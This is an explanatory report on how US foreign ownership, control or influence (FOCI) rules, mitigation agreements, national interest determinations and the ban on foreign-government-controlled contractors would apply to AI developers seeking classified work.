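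A developer may not know who invested in its investors, and a fund may have promised its limited partners confidentiality. It is best to secure this information before accepting the money. Otherwise, the developer may discover that it can't complete its ownership chart only after an agency has sponsored it.

### Influence without shares

A company with no foreign shareholders can still be under FOCI. Loans are the clearest case. A foreign lender may have the right to take over operations if the company misses a payment, or to convert the debt into shares. The legal test covers power the lender could use later, even if it has no say in the company now. The SF 328 therefore requires details of collateral, default procedures and any terms that would let outsiders take control. A loan from a US bank raises the same issue if a foreign person owns or controls the bank.

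Large customers can also have power over a company. If a foreign telephone company provided 20% of a developer's revenue, it could threaten to leave unless the developer moved engineers from a military project to the telephone company's project. Jones notes that one such customer can bring a wholly American-owned company into a FOCI review. Many AI developers that sell worldwide will probably exceed the 15% limit on combined foreign revenue, although thousands of small customers in different countries would have much less leverage than one large buyer.

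Foreign suppliers pose a different risk because they could tamper with a product or stop delivering it. White & Case reports that DCSA looks for "backdoors", "side doors" and "front doors" because it is concerned about front companies and weak points in supply chains. For an AI developer, relevant suppliers could include an overseas firm that labels training data or writes software used in a government version of the model. Officials can require a company to change a loan or contract, or to reduce its foreign income, without requiring changes to its share structure.

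### Reporting changes and deals under negotiation

A cleared company must submit an updated SF 328 whenever the information it previously reported changes materially. It can leave out answers that have not changed, but it must explain how its foreign ties differ from those in the last submission. The reporting rule does not list which changes are material. *ISL 2009-03* (2009), issued by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, contains a non-exhaustive table of circumstances that contractors must report. A developer should check DCSA's current guidance before relying on that table.

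The Code of Federal Regulations requires a cleared company to tell DCSA in writing when it enters discussions that may reasonably lead to effective foreign ownership or control. For a proposed foreign merger, acquisition or takeover, the company must give notice when negotiations begin. It must name the potential investor, describe the type of transaction and provide a plan for dealing with the resulting FOCI, along with the relevant purchase, loan and shareholder agreements.

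If an investor has sent the company a Schedule 13D, the securities filing for holdings above 5% of a class of voting shares, the company must forward a copy with its report.

A developer negotiating the sale of a 2% stake without special rights probably doesn't have to report the talks, because the deal would not lead to foreign control. It may still have to report the completed investment. A cleared company can't wait until a deal is signed to report talks about a much larger stake, or a small one with wide vetoes, though dealmakers may prefer to keep such talks secret until then. The company can mark its SF 328 as submitted in confidence, and the government will then invoke any applicable exemptions to keep the form from public release.

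The regulations also allow DCSA to adjust the restrictions on a company whose ownership hasn't changed if there is a new foreign intelligence threat. A fund from a country that seemed harmless when the fund invested could become a problem years later.

### Challenging a decision

A company can dispute a FOCI finding. Both sets of regulations require the agency to tell companies how they can appeal, but those provisions do not set a deadline for a decision or provide for an independent judge. A successful appeal would not guarantee access, because the head of any federal agency still has the authority to limit or refuse access to that agency's classified information.

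A company may therefore do better to change its foreign ties than to contest the judgment. If a foreign investor gives up its veto or sells its shares, or the company repays a loan that raised concerns, the company can report the change. DCSA may then find that the company is no longer under FOCI.

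## The agreements that limit foreign owners, and how they have worked

The regulations describe five standard instruments for mitigating foreign ownership. The choice among them depends mainly on whether the investor can put someone on the board and whether it effectively controls the company. The table combines the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations with DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the agency's public comparison of the instruments.

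| Instrument | When it may be enough | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | No change | Its shares and votes | Access to classified information, and any post that could influence classified work |
| Security control agreement | The investor is entitled to a seat but does not control the company | At least one outside director, alongside the investor's representative | Its seat and a direct voice in the business | Access to classified information |
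| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, one or two representatives of the owner | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business | Control of the board, and access to classified information |
| Proxy agreement | The same | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Legal title, profits and a say over a few exceptional decisions | Its votes and its seats |
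| Voting trust | The same | Three trustees and any directors they elect | Profits and a say over the same decisions | Its votes, its seats and legal title |

DCSA adapts the standard texts to each company and can combine instruments.

### Investors without control

The investment fund from the previous section holds 12% of an AI developer. If its shares carry one vote each and it has no right to choose a director, a board resolution may be enough. DCSA gives a similar example of a British national who owns 10% of a company's voting stock and cannot appoint anyone to the board.

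In the resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder, describe its shares and certify that it does not need and will not receive classified information, and can be effectively kept from it. Under the eCFR text, they also certify that the company will not give the shareholder or its representatives positions that would let them influence policies affecting classified work. The company gives copies to its directors and key managers, and the board must confirm to DCSA every year that the resolution is still effective. No outsider joins the board to check compliance, which is acceptable only because the investor already had little power.

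DCSA also uses a stricter version called a special board resolution. Kitzman (2023), in *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*, a briefing by the head of the agency's vetting division, listed it for minority investments in which the remaining risks concern operations and influence, though adjacent columns of the slide contradict each other on whether the investor has any control. ISI, a private seller of compliance services, reports in *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* that the special board resolution is the most common FOCI plan in DCSA's portfolio, and that the agency increasingly requires a "quality management plan" with it as a catch-all supplement. The first claim is plausible, since small stakes without board seats are presumably much more common than takeovers.

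If the fund had negotiated a board seat along with its 12% stake, the developer would probably need a security control agreement. DCSA gives the example of a Danish corporation whose 25% stake entitles it to appoint a director. This "inside director" can take part in running the business but cannot see classified information. The company must also appoint at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen with no ties to the company or the investor. Kitzman said outside directors are meant to balance the inside directors, so a developer that gives a foreign investor two seats would probably need more than one outside director. A security control agreement does not restrict the kinds of classified information the company may receive.

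A resolution or a security control agreement may not be enough even when a foreign investor holds few shares. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era* notes that a foreign stake of 5% or more can require mitigation, and that additional rights, such as a veto over board decisions, may require more than these two lighter instruments. This matters for startups, whose investors often ask for vetoes.

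Some foreign investors' vetoes probably put a clearance at much less risk than others. Even under a proxy agreement, which otherwise excludes the owner from the company's affairs, the owner may keep the right to approve a merger, the sale of most of the company's assets, a pledge of its assets or stock, its dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. A minority investor's veto over the same matters protects the value of its investment and would presumably concern DCSA less than a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive. A developer that wants classified work could try to give its foreign investors only the first kind of veto.

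### Investors with control

If the fund's shares carried ten votes each, it would hold about 58% of the votes and could ordinarily elect the whole board. The developer would then need one of the three stricter agreements. A fund without a majority of the votes could also trigger this requirement, because the test is effective control.

A special security agreement gives the owner a say in the business but not a majority of the board. Under DCSA's standard arrangement, the fund would get one or two seats on a board of five to seven, even though it holds 58% of the votes. The outside directors always outnumber the fund's representatives, but they are not always a majority of the full board. On a seven-member board with three outside directors, two company officers and two representatives of the fund, the officers could join the fund's representatives and outvote the outside directors four to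 three, unless the agreement gives the outside directors a veto. The officers' independence therefore matters too, especially if their careers or the value of their shares depend on the fund's continued support.

The main drawback of a special security agreement is that the government may have to make a further finding before the company can receive proscribed information, such as Top Secret material. Proxy agreements and voting trusts do not have this limit, so a company may accept one of them to get work that would otherwise be difficult to obtain.

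Under a proxy agreement, the owner transfers its voting rights to three cleared, government-approved US citizens, called proxy holders. All three join the board, and only they can elect its other members. The owner has no representative on the board. Apart from the exceptional decisions listed above, the proxy holders make every decision a shareholder normally could, with complete freedom to act independently of the owner. The two sides may still consult each other where the law and the agreement allow it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the owner retains only "the status of a beneficiary".

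A company under a proxy agreement must also be organized and financed so that it can survive as a business independently of its foreign owner. That could be hard for an AI developer that spends more than it earns and is counting on the owner to pay for its next data center. Its proxy holders might have full legal authority but still be unable to risk displeasing the owner. The developer would need other sources of capital before it could make a convincing case for a proxy agreement.

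A voting trust works nearly the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. Both allow the same access to classified information, so an owner would ordinarily have little reason to prefer the trust.

Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years, according to DCSA. An AI developer may need changes much sooner, because a new funding round can give an investor a board seat or reduce a majority investor to a minority stake. The rules allow DCSA to switch to a less or more restrictive arrangement when ownership changes.

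### Influence that does not come from shares

A company influenced by a foreign lender or customer may have no foreign votes to restrict, so the regulations suggest other remedies. The company can renegotiate or end a loan or contract, pay off problem debt, reduce its foreign income, or show that it could survive without that income. It can also assign oversight to particular directors, set up an executive committee for matters that affect classified work, or separate the unit that does that work from the rest of the company.

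The previous section described a developer that earned 20% of its revenue from a foreign telephone company. Outgrowing that dependence would be slow. If the contract brought in $20 million of the developer's $100 million in annual revenue, total revenue would have to reach $400 million before the contract's share fell to 5%, the level at which the SF 328 requires companies to disclose a single customer. The regulations do not require the share to fall that far. Amending the contract so that the customer cannot leave at short notice, or cannot direct how the developer assigns its engineers, might address the actual risk much sooner.

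A compliance executive or banker may find these remedies more familiar than a proxy board, but the remedies can cost more. A company that ends a foreign loan has to find the money elsewhere, while a special security agreement lets the foreign money stay in the company.

### Outside directors and the government security committee

All the instruments except the board resolution depend on people with no stake in the foreign owner's success. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold clearances at the same level as the company's. New appointees must be "completely disinterested" and have no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA may also consider how many other boards they sit on and how long they have served.

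Outside directors have to keep the owner separate from classified work, while proxy holders and trustees have to insulate the entire company from the owner. A proxy holder therefore has to be able to run a business as well as protect classified information.

AI developers may struggle to find directors who are independent and understand the technology. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for, advised or invested in one of the few companies that build them. A retired intelligence official would more easily meet the independence rule but might not recognize that a request for a model's training data or test results could reveal something about classified work. A special security agreement normally calls for three of these directors, so a developer could appoint people with different backgrounds.

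The outside directors, proxy holders or trustees form a permanent board committee with the company officers who are cleared directors. This government security committee makes sure that the company protects classified information and that any violations are promptly investigated and reported. Under a special security agreement, the three outside directors have a majority on the committee even if they lack one on the full board. According to DCSA, the committee also oversees export-controlled material.

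The company's security officer advises the committee, attends its meetings and works under its authority. Management chooses the security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the choice and to any replacement. A chief executive therefore cannot dismiss a security officer who objects to sharing something with an investor unless the chair agrees to a replacement. A technology control officer, who deals with technical information that foreigners may not receive without permission, also advises the committee.

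Each year, starting one year after the agreement takes effect, the chair sends DCSA a report on how the company has carried it out. The report must describe any breaches, including accidental ones, and what the company did about them. It also covers changes in security procedures, key managers, ownership and corporate structure. DCSA must meet the committee at least once a year to discuss compliance, practical problems and whether the controls need adjusting. Under the government-wide rules in the eCFR, every mitigation measure must also specify what the government can do if the company breaks its terms or fails to protect classified information.

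### The supplements

The main agreement settles who has power over the company. Separate plans, called supplements, cover daily operations, so the company can change a network or an office procedure without renegotiating the main agreement. DCSA does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved all the supplements it requires. A developer that has signed a special security agreement but is still redesigning its email system may therefore still have to wait for its clearance.

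The technology control plan limits what employees and visitors who are not US citizens can see. It may require distinctive badges, escorts, separate work areas and special briefings. The company needs this plan even if its foreign owner never visits, because the restrictions also apply to the company's own staff. An AI developer with many foreign researchers would have to decide which of them could enter each work area or open each code repository used in a classified project. The plan would cover unclassified model weights only if export rules applied or DCSA specifically required it.

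In the electronic communications plan, the company explains how it will separate its networks from those of the foreign owner and the owner's other businesses. The plan must include a detailed description and diagram of the network, and cover firewalls, remote administration, maintenance and, where appropriate, separate email servers. DCSA applies the plan to telephone and video calls as well as email. Kitzman added that the plan should make it possible to monitor all communications between the company and those affiliates.

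The affiliated operations plan covers business between the company and its owner or the owner's other companies. If a foreign fund that owned the developer also controlled a firm that rented data centers to it, the plan would have to state who could visit the data centers, what information the landlord would receive and how the two companies would handle repairs. It covers services in both directions, so it would also apply if the fund's companies used the developer's models.

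DCSA may also require a plan showing where the company and its foreign affiliates have their offices, because they generally cannot share premises.

These plans mainly address problems that arise when a foreign manufacturer buys an American supplier and wants to merge the two companies' computers, purchasing departments and offices. A purely financial investor may share none of these with an AI developer, so the network and operations plans could be fairly simple. Most of the difficulty would come from the investor's votes, vetoes and requests for information. An investor that also sells chips, rents out data centers or resells the developer's models would be much more like the foreign manufacturer.

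### Daily life under a proxy agreement

Sparton, an American defense contractor, shows how far the restrictions can reach. *FOCI*, a briefing by its security director (Koleff, 2025), describes how Sparton operates under a proxy agreement, while its direct parent, another US company, operates under a special security agreement. The foreign owner is above that parent.

Employees who want to meet someone from the foreign owner or its affiliates in person must request approval seven days ahead and explain why a call would not be enough. This applies anywhere, even at a trade show. Calls also need advance coordination. Visitors from an affiliate must wear a foreign visitor's badge and be escorted at all times, even if they are US citizens. If the foreign parent asks about protected technical information, employees are told to reply, "I can't answer that question," and must report anyone who persists.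 Employees also cannot use software that the foreign parent developed or customized.

The US parent faces fewer restrictions. Because it has its own agreement, DCSA does not count it as an affiliate of the foreign owner, and it serves as a buffer between that owner and Sparton. Its employees can enter Sparton's premises without an escort if they notify Sparton first. It can provide legal, financial, personnel and other services if Sparton asks for them, but it cannot impose them. Both companies track these services, and their security committees receive quarterly reports.

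Four subjects remain off limits to the US parent unless Sparton's committee approves: Sparton's computer networks, its employees' performance and pay, data that is classified or technically sensitive for its customers, and direct dealings with those customers. Pay matters to security because a parent that decides on bonuses can influence a company without seeing any of its secrets.

Koleff's briefing describes what the rules require, but not how often employees break them. It does show why an AI developer that worked closely with its foreign owner would find a proxy agreement burdensome. Engineers training a model in the owner's data center might need to speak to its technicians several times a day, but DCSA recognizes no routine business visits under a proxy agreement. A special security agreement would be more flexible, because DCSA recognizes such visits under it and lets the security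 committee decide how much notice they require.

### How common, slow and costly the agreements are

GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reported that about 630 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities, or roughly 5%, had mitigation agreements in June 2017. The figure combines all types of agreement. It also counts facilities, not companies, so a large contractor with one agreement could account for many of them.

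The government could not have produced even that total in 2005, when GAO examined the system. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, had central records only of voting trusts, proxy agreements and special security agreements. It kept records of the less restrictive arrangements in paper files in its field offices.

ISI's *FOCI Requirements Expand to Non-Classified Contractors* gives a newer and much larger figure of about 2,500 companies under FOCI review before a planned expansion to unclassified work. A company under review may not need an agreement, and ISI does not explain how it arrived at the number, so the figure does not show that the number of agreements has quadrupled since 2017.

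Negotiations slowed during the 2010s. The Department of Defense told Congress in a 2015 report that mitigation plans took an average of 93 days to approve and implement. In its 2017 report, the average was 204 days. Officials told GAO that the agreements had grown more complex and required more coordination between the contractor, the Defense Security Service and the contracting agency. One official said the analysis also used more information than before. The 40 weeks or more that MITRE's interviewees commonly reported in 2025 include the initial review, so they do not prove that the negotiations themselves have slowed further.

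Companies also lose time before negotiations start. At a March 2026 meeting of the government-industry advisory committee, an industry representative said that the SF 328's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that it took months of internal work to answer. The representative asked DCSA to narrow it (NISPPAC, 2026).

There appears to be no official estimate of what the agreements cost. Expenses are likely to include the outside directors' fees, a security officer and a technology control officer, separate computer systems, and lawyers. A proxy company may also have to buy services that its owner already provides to other subsidiaries. The largest burden for an AI developer may be lost time, if an investor's engineers have to wait a week to discuss a fault or the developer has to turn down cheap computing power from an affiliate. Such burdens would be much lighter for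 a developer whose only foreign shareholder is a passive fund.

### Reliance on what companies report

An agreement can work only if DCSA knows that a company needs one. In its 2005 review, GAO criticized the Defense Security Service for depending on companies to report their own foreign ties. The rules required companies to report important changes but set no deadline, and the form did not ask when a change had happened.

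GAO examined 27 case files and found several long delays:

- A contractor waited 21 months to report foreign influence after awarding a subcontract to a foreign entity.
- Another hired a foreign national as its president. The government found out nine months later, when an inspector saw it on the company's website.
- A foreign national sat on a third contractor's board for 15 months before GAO itself discovered it.
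- A foreign buyer acquired a contractor, which appeared to keep its access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place.

In the last case, the company said it had reported the takeover. The government left its clearance in place, although the rules then in force required a suspension. Company officials described a similar two-month gap after another foreign takeover. Some field offices said they would suspend the clearance in these situations, while others rarely did so if the company was cooperating. The current rules follow the more lenient approach while a company negotiates in good faith.

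The Department of Defense rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly agreed with the eighth. It argued that the existing process was adequate and that collecting the dates of foreign transactions would not help protect classified information. GAO replied that the department had offered no evidence and was relying on "blind faith".

GAO had the better argument about dates. Officials cannot respond to a foreign takeover until they learn of it, and they cannot tell how often companies report late unless they know when the transactions occurred. But 27 files were too few to show how common the problem was. GAO's examples concern delays and missed reports, and none describes a foreign owner obtaining secrets.

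By April 2018, the department had implemented 13 of GAO's 16 recommendations from 2004 and 2005 on industrial security. GAO found that specialists at headquarters had taken over much of the analysis of foreign ownership from field staff. They also circulated a weekly digest of business news that might reveal unreported deals. According to Kitzman, DCSA's continuous monitoring now also includes automated data feeds.

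News reports may alert DCSA when a foreign company buys a well-known contractor or a state fund joins a large funding round, but they are unlikely to reveal a side letter that gives a small investor access to technical information or a veto over the budget. ISI's *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance* warns that companies tied to adversarial countries sometimes buy stakes below the reporting threshold and negotiate such rights. DCSA still depends heavily on honest answers to the SF 328 to learn of these terms, and privately held AI developers publish much less about their investors than listed companies do.

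Once an agreement is in place, the outside directors provide a further check. They must report breaches and can question management much more often than DCSA can, but they learn much of what they know from the same managers and security officer. A company with only a board resolution lacks even this check.

### Too few inspectors

In 2005, the required yearly reviews and meetings did not always take place. Two field officers told GAO they had not held the annual meeting, one with a company under a proxy agreement and the other with a company under a security control agreement. A third believed that a company under a special security agreement needed a review only every 18 months because it kept no classified material on site. Some inspectors also said they lacked the training to understand complex ownership structures and loan agreements.

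The Defense Security Service remained short of staff and could not review about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016, according to GAO. An average field office had about eight inspectors for 470 facilities, or nearly 60 each. Companies with mitigation agreements were among the top priorities for review, so the share of them reviewed was probably higher than the overall share.

The most recent audit suggests that this priority has not solved the problem. According to GAO's April 2026 report, DCSA's 2024 guidance named foreign-influenced facilities not reviewed for more than 18 months as one of the agency's main risks. In fiscal 2023, it completed only about a third of all the reviews it was supposed to do, though the number of reviews rose by 28% over the next two years.

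In 2023, DCSA asked for more staff. Its preferred plan would have added 436 inspectors, computer security specialists and field managers over several years, more than doubling its industrial security staff of 394. By September 2025, the Pentagon office that supervises DCSA had not adopted this plan or either of two smaller alternatives. Officials there said that DCSA had not provided enough data or shown clearly enough which policies required the extra staff.

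The agency grew in fiscal 2025, but most of the new staff went to headquarters. It had 329 people in the field that year, compared with 319 in 2021. It has tried to cope partly by assigning about 5,000 simpler facilities to a national center that works remotely. The center does not take facilities under FOCI, so those remain with the regional offices. The Mid-Atlantic region has about 45% of the facilities under FOCI.

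Remote inspections would be a poor substitute for visits to these companies. Officials in eight of GAO's 12 focus groups said that on-site reviews were critical for finding violations, and one estimated that visits revealed 90% of them. An inspector can read a developer's network diagram remotely but may have to visit to notice that an investor's technician has a desk in a part of the building where they shouldn't be working.

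The Department of Defense accepted all of GAO's recommendations in 2026, unlike in 2005, including one to produce a plan for dealing with the staff shortage. The plan may not lead to more inspections. Officials were considering requiring reviews less often or transferring some of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Less frequent reviews would make the schedule more realistic, but the security committees of foreign-owned companies would go longer between checks. As of January 2026, the department had not decided, and it expected to issue its revised manual that year.

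## Top Secret and other restricted categories, and owners that are governments

A mitigation agreement can make a foreign-owned company eligible for a clearance, but a company under a special security agreement may also need a national interest determination before it can receive the most sensitive information, called proscribed information. If a foreign government controls the company, a federal statute also prohibits the Defense and Energy Departments from giving it contracts that require proscribed information, unless they waive the ban.

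### The five categories and who controls them

The table draws on definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations and on the Department of the Air Force's *National Interest Determinations* (2023), a handbook for officials who handle these cases. A program executive officer is a senior official who oversees a group of acquisition programs.

| Category | What it covers | Who controls it | Who makes the final decision for an Air Force contract |
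|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Information whose leak could cause exceptionally grave damage | The official who classified it | Program executive officer |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons design, the production of special nuclear material and its use to generate energy | Department of Energy | Program executive officer |
| Communications security material | Material used to protect government communications, such as classified encryption keys | National Security Agency | Program executive officer |
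| Sensitive compartmented information | Intelligence about sources, methods or analytical processes, or derived from them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Special access programs | Programs with more protection than their classification level normally requires | The Air Force's special access program office | The same office |

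Secret and Confidential information is not proscribed unless it also belongs to one of the last four categories. A foreign-controlled AI developer under a special security agreement could therefore adapt a model for Secret logistics work without a national interest determination. It could still need one if it connected its own office to a Secret network, because that would probably require encryption devices with classified keys, which fall under the communications security category. Encryption devices with no keys or only unclassified ones are not proscribed.

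Sensitive compartmented information matters most to a developer that wants to know who is trying to steal its model weights. Suppose a US agency learns of a planned theft by intercepting the hackers' messages. The details most useful to the developer, such as the date and the employee whose account the hackers plan to use, could also reveal that someone is reading those messages. The agency therefore has good reason to restrict the report. It might release a version without those details, but the developer's security staff would learn less from it.

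### When a company needs a national interest determination

A national interest determination is a finding that giving a foreign-controlled company access to proscribed information is consistent with US national security interests. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company under FOCI needs one if a contracting agency requires it to have access to proscribed information and DCSA proposes to mitigate the FOCI with a special security agreement.

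Companies under the other four standard instruments don't need the finding, so the developer whose 12% investor has one board seat could normally receive Top Secret information without it.

Only the government can start the process. According to the Department of the Air Force, a company may help prepare the request, but officials don't have to pursue it if access isn't justified. The request describes the company's ownership, the work, any other way to meet the agency's needs, and the benefit to national security. DCSA then assesses foreign influence and the threat from foreign intelligence services.

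The Air Force tells the deciding official to consider how the mission would be affected if the company could not see the information, including whether any other company could do the work, and whether foreign countries are interested in the technology. The first consideration could help an AI developer with an unusually capable model, but the second could hurt it, since foreign intelligence services are likely to want the model too.

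### Who decides, and how long it takes

The published rules conflict over who makes the final decision. Both sets of federal regulations assign it to the cognizant security agency, usually DCSA. The Information Security Oversight Office explained that this agency would make the finding when it decided on the company's eligibility, to streamline the process. But the Department of Defense's manual for officials handling FOCI cases, issued in 2014 and last amended in 2021, leaves the decision to the contracting agency, and the Air Force's 2023 handbook gives most of these decisions to program executives.

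The regulations should prevail over a manual or handbook. But in practice, a developer needs a program executive who wants its work enough to support the request, regardless of who signs the final decision.

Three agencies must also agree before the company can receive the information they control: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information, the Energy Department for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security material. Each can agree to access for one contract, a whole program or all future work involving its category. If one agency agrees before the others, the company can start using that agency's information once DCSA notifies it.

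Each agency has 30 days after receiving DCSA's request to agree or refuse in writing. An agency that needs more information can instead ask for it and propose a timetable within those 30 days. After that, it only has to send an update every 30 days until it decides.

The Department of Defense manual also gives DCSA 30 days to notify the contracting agency that it needs a determination, and gives the agency another 30 days to respond. A case could therefore take 90 days without anyone missing a deadline.

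National interest determinations used to take so long that some companies accepted proxy agreements to avoid the wait, according to Law360's *How DOD Is Streamlining National Interest Determinations*, an article on a policy that took effect in February 2015.

Companies have asked for more radical changes. The Information Security Oversight Office rejected a presumption that the government would approve requests, citing the risk to national security, especially for certain categories. It also said that no agency could evaluate companies before a purchase began. *DoD Proposes Amendments to National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (Burd, Capeloto and colleagues, 2023) reports that some commenters on the contractor rulebook wanted to abolish the determinations. The Department of Defense replied that this was outside the scope of the rule.

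A favorable finding can last for years, because the three agencies don't have to agree again when the company renews its contract or special security agreement, as long as the access requirements stay the same. But DCSA must reconsider the company's access if it learns of damaging information about the company, a threat to the category of information, a material change in foreign influence or poor compliance with the security rules. For an AI developer, a funding round that gives a foreign investor new rights could be a material change.

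The Department of the Air Force handbook states that the finding does not authorize disclosure to any foreign government, non-US citizen or non-US entity, so it does not allow the company to show the information to its foreign owner.

### What happens if the government refuses

If one of the three agencies refuses, the company can't have that agency's information. A developer might work on a Top Secret military project but be unable to read the intelligence reports its security staff want. DCSA must also consider whether the reason for the refusal makes the company unfit for other classified information or calls for a stricter mitigation agreement.

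If DCSA cannot make a favorable finding, it must consider an alternative to the special security agreement or reassess the company's eligibility. The owner could accept a proxy agreement or voting trust. The contracting agency could also change the contract so that the company no longer needs proscribed information, or transfer the contract to another company.

The company may never learn why an agency denied its request. The agency must give DCSA its reasons in writing, but the Air Force handbook instructs officials to tell the contractor only whether they approved or denied the request.

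### The exemption for companies from close allies

Congress removed the national interest determination requirement for some allied companies in section 842 of the 2019 defense authorization act. Covered companies have not needed a determination since October 1, 2020, according to the text in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*. They still need a clearance and a special security agreement.

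The exemption covers a subsidiary in the United States if its ultimate parent and every intermediate parent are located in countries that belong to the National Technology and Industrial Base. This is a legal grouping of the defense and technology industries of the United States and some close allies. An American subsidiary that a British group owned through a Luxembourg holding company would not qualify, because Luxembourg is not part of the base.

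Congress has since expanded the grouping. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* now list the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same list and says Congress added New Zealand in the fiscal 2023 defense act. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress ordered a study of whether to add Israel, but Israel is not yet a member.

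In July 2026, the contractor rulebook's definition of the grouping still omitted New Zealand. The omission probably doesn't matter, because the rulebook's separate definition of a covered company refers to the statute. The military's purchasing rules already include New Zealand in their *Definitions*.

The list excludes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Singapore and Japan, all home to investors in leading AI developers. If an investor from one of these countries took control of a developer under a special security agreement, the developer would ordinarily need a determination before receiving proscribed information. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the cognizant security agency exempt other companies from this requirement for particular categories, under conditions set in the agency's guidance.

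The exemption may not cover a developer even if its investor is from a listed country. The contractor rulebook defines a parent as an entity that owns a majority of another's voting securities. If a Canadian fund controlled a developer through 40% of the votes and some contractual rights, the developer might need a special security agreement but would probably not count as the fund's subsidiary. If the fund had no control, the developer would normally need neither the agreement nor the exemption.

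Another law, passed in 2017, allows the Secretary of Defense to exempt particular organizations from some of the FOCI rules themselves if the organizations are owned or controlled from the listed countries. The Secretary must find that the exemption would improve collaboration, serve national security and not increase the risk of disclosing classified or sensitive information. The Secretary of State must agree, and Congress must receive notice.

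### The ban on companies that foreign governments control

Section 4874 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1992, goes further than the ordinary FOCI rules. It bars the Departments of Defense and Energy from awarding a contract under a national security program to an entity controlled by a foreign government if the entity would need proscribed information to do the work. Section 842 removes only the need for a national interest determination, so the ban would still apply to a developer controlled by the Canadian government.

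The ban covers contracts with the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense. It does not mention contracts awarded by other departments, such as Commerce, but the FOCI rules would still apply to those contracts.

The statute's definition of such an entity covers organizations that a foreign government effectively owns or controls, as well as people who act for a foreign government. The Secretary of the department awarding the contract decides who meets the definition. The definition excludes organizations that a foreign government owned but did not control before October 23, 1992. The leading AI developers were founded after that date, so they do not qualify for the exclusion.

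The Department of Defense gives a more precise test in its contract provision *Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government* (2022). A foreign government effectively owns or controls a company if it has the power to control the election, appointment or tenure of the company's officers or of a majority of its directors. This power may be indirect or unused, and may come from shares, a contract or the operation of law.

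The provision also covers power held through any entity that a foreign government controls. Its definition of a foreign government includes political subdivisions, agencies and instrumentalities, so a sovereign wealth fund owned by an emirate would almost certainly count. A company bidding for a contract must disclose any foreign government interest that amounts to control, including one held through its parent companies.

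The following examples apply that test to a developer with nine directors. Each share carries one vote unless the table says otherwise.

| The state fund's stake and rights | Directors it can choose | Does the government control the developer under the defense test? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of shares and no special rights | None | No |
| 12% of shares and a right to one board seat | One | No |
| 12% of shares and a contractual right to choose five directors | Five | Yes |
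| 12% of shares with ten votes each, or about 58% of all votes | Ordinarily all nine | Yes |
| 12% of shares and a right to dismiss the chief executive at any time | None | Probably, because it controls an officer's tenure |

A small passive stake doesn't trigger the ban because its owner can't decide who runs the company. The same stake would trigger it if a side agreement let the owner choose five of the nine directors. The test doesn't depend on the amount invested, so a state could supply most of a developer's capital in exchange for nonvoting shares and still not count as controlling it.

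A veto over the choice of chief executive is a harder case, because the fund can't appoint its own candidate but could reject everyone else until the board accepted its choice. A developer that wants to avoid the ban should resist giving a state fund this right, even if the fund promises not to use it.

The *Definitions* in the Energy Department's acquisition rules set a broader test, which covers a foreign government's power to "control or influence" the election or appointment of a company's officers or directors. A fund with a right to one board seat passes the defense test in the table but might fail this one. Read literally, the energy test could even cover a state fund with a few ordinary votes, though officials would presumably require more influence than that. A developer with any state investor should ask the Energy Department how it reads the test before bidding on nuclear weapons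 work.

### Waivers

The Secretary of either department may waive the ban after determining that a waiver is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". The law also allows waivers for some environmental cleanup contracts, but those are unlikely to help an AI developer.

"Essential" is a higher standard than the one for a national interest determination, which requires only that access be consistent with national security interests. An agency that could buy a comparable model from another developer would struggle to meet the higher standard. The White House wants agencies to have several AI suppliers, and the more they have, the harder it will be to argue that any one is essential.

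Under the Department of Defense manual, the contracting agency requests the waiver from the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security and attaches the proposed national interest determination. A government-controlled developer under a special security agreement would therefore ordinarily need both the waiver and the determination. If the Under Secretary refuses, the developer can propose a proxy agreement or a voting trust. Otherwise, it can't receive proscribed information.

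### How a proxy agreement removes government control

The Department of Defense doesn't require a waiver for a company cleared under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, because it considers both to "effectively negate foreign government control". Both arrangements can also do this under the government-wide regulations.

Under the defense test, a state fund with 58% of the developer's votes is the controlling owner because it can elect a majority of the board and, through the board, choose the chief executive. Once proxy holders or trustees cast those votes instead, the fund loses that power.

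The vetoes the fund may keep, such as one over a merger, can affect the company's future but don't let the fund choose who runs it.

DCSA must approve this solution, and it might refuse if, for instance, it doubts that the developer could survive without the state's money. If the state's control comes only from a contractual right to choose five of the nine directors, the developer may do better to renegotiate that right. If the fund had only one seat and no other power over the company, it would fall outside the defense test, and a security control agreement might be enough to mitigate its remaining influence.

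### Limited eligibility without mitigation

In exceptional cases, a foreign-influenced company can get limited access to classified information without any mitigation agreement. The regulations call this a limited entity eligibility determination. It is for companies that are unable or unwilling to limit their foreign owner's power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the main conditions are that:

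- the access is consistent with US national security interests;
- the contracting agency tells DCSA that the company needs classified information to perform the contract;
- the United States has an industrial security agreement with the government of the country where the foreign influence comes from; and
- the company meets the other eligibility conditions, with some flexibility on its managers' citizenship.

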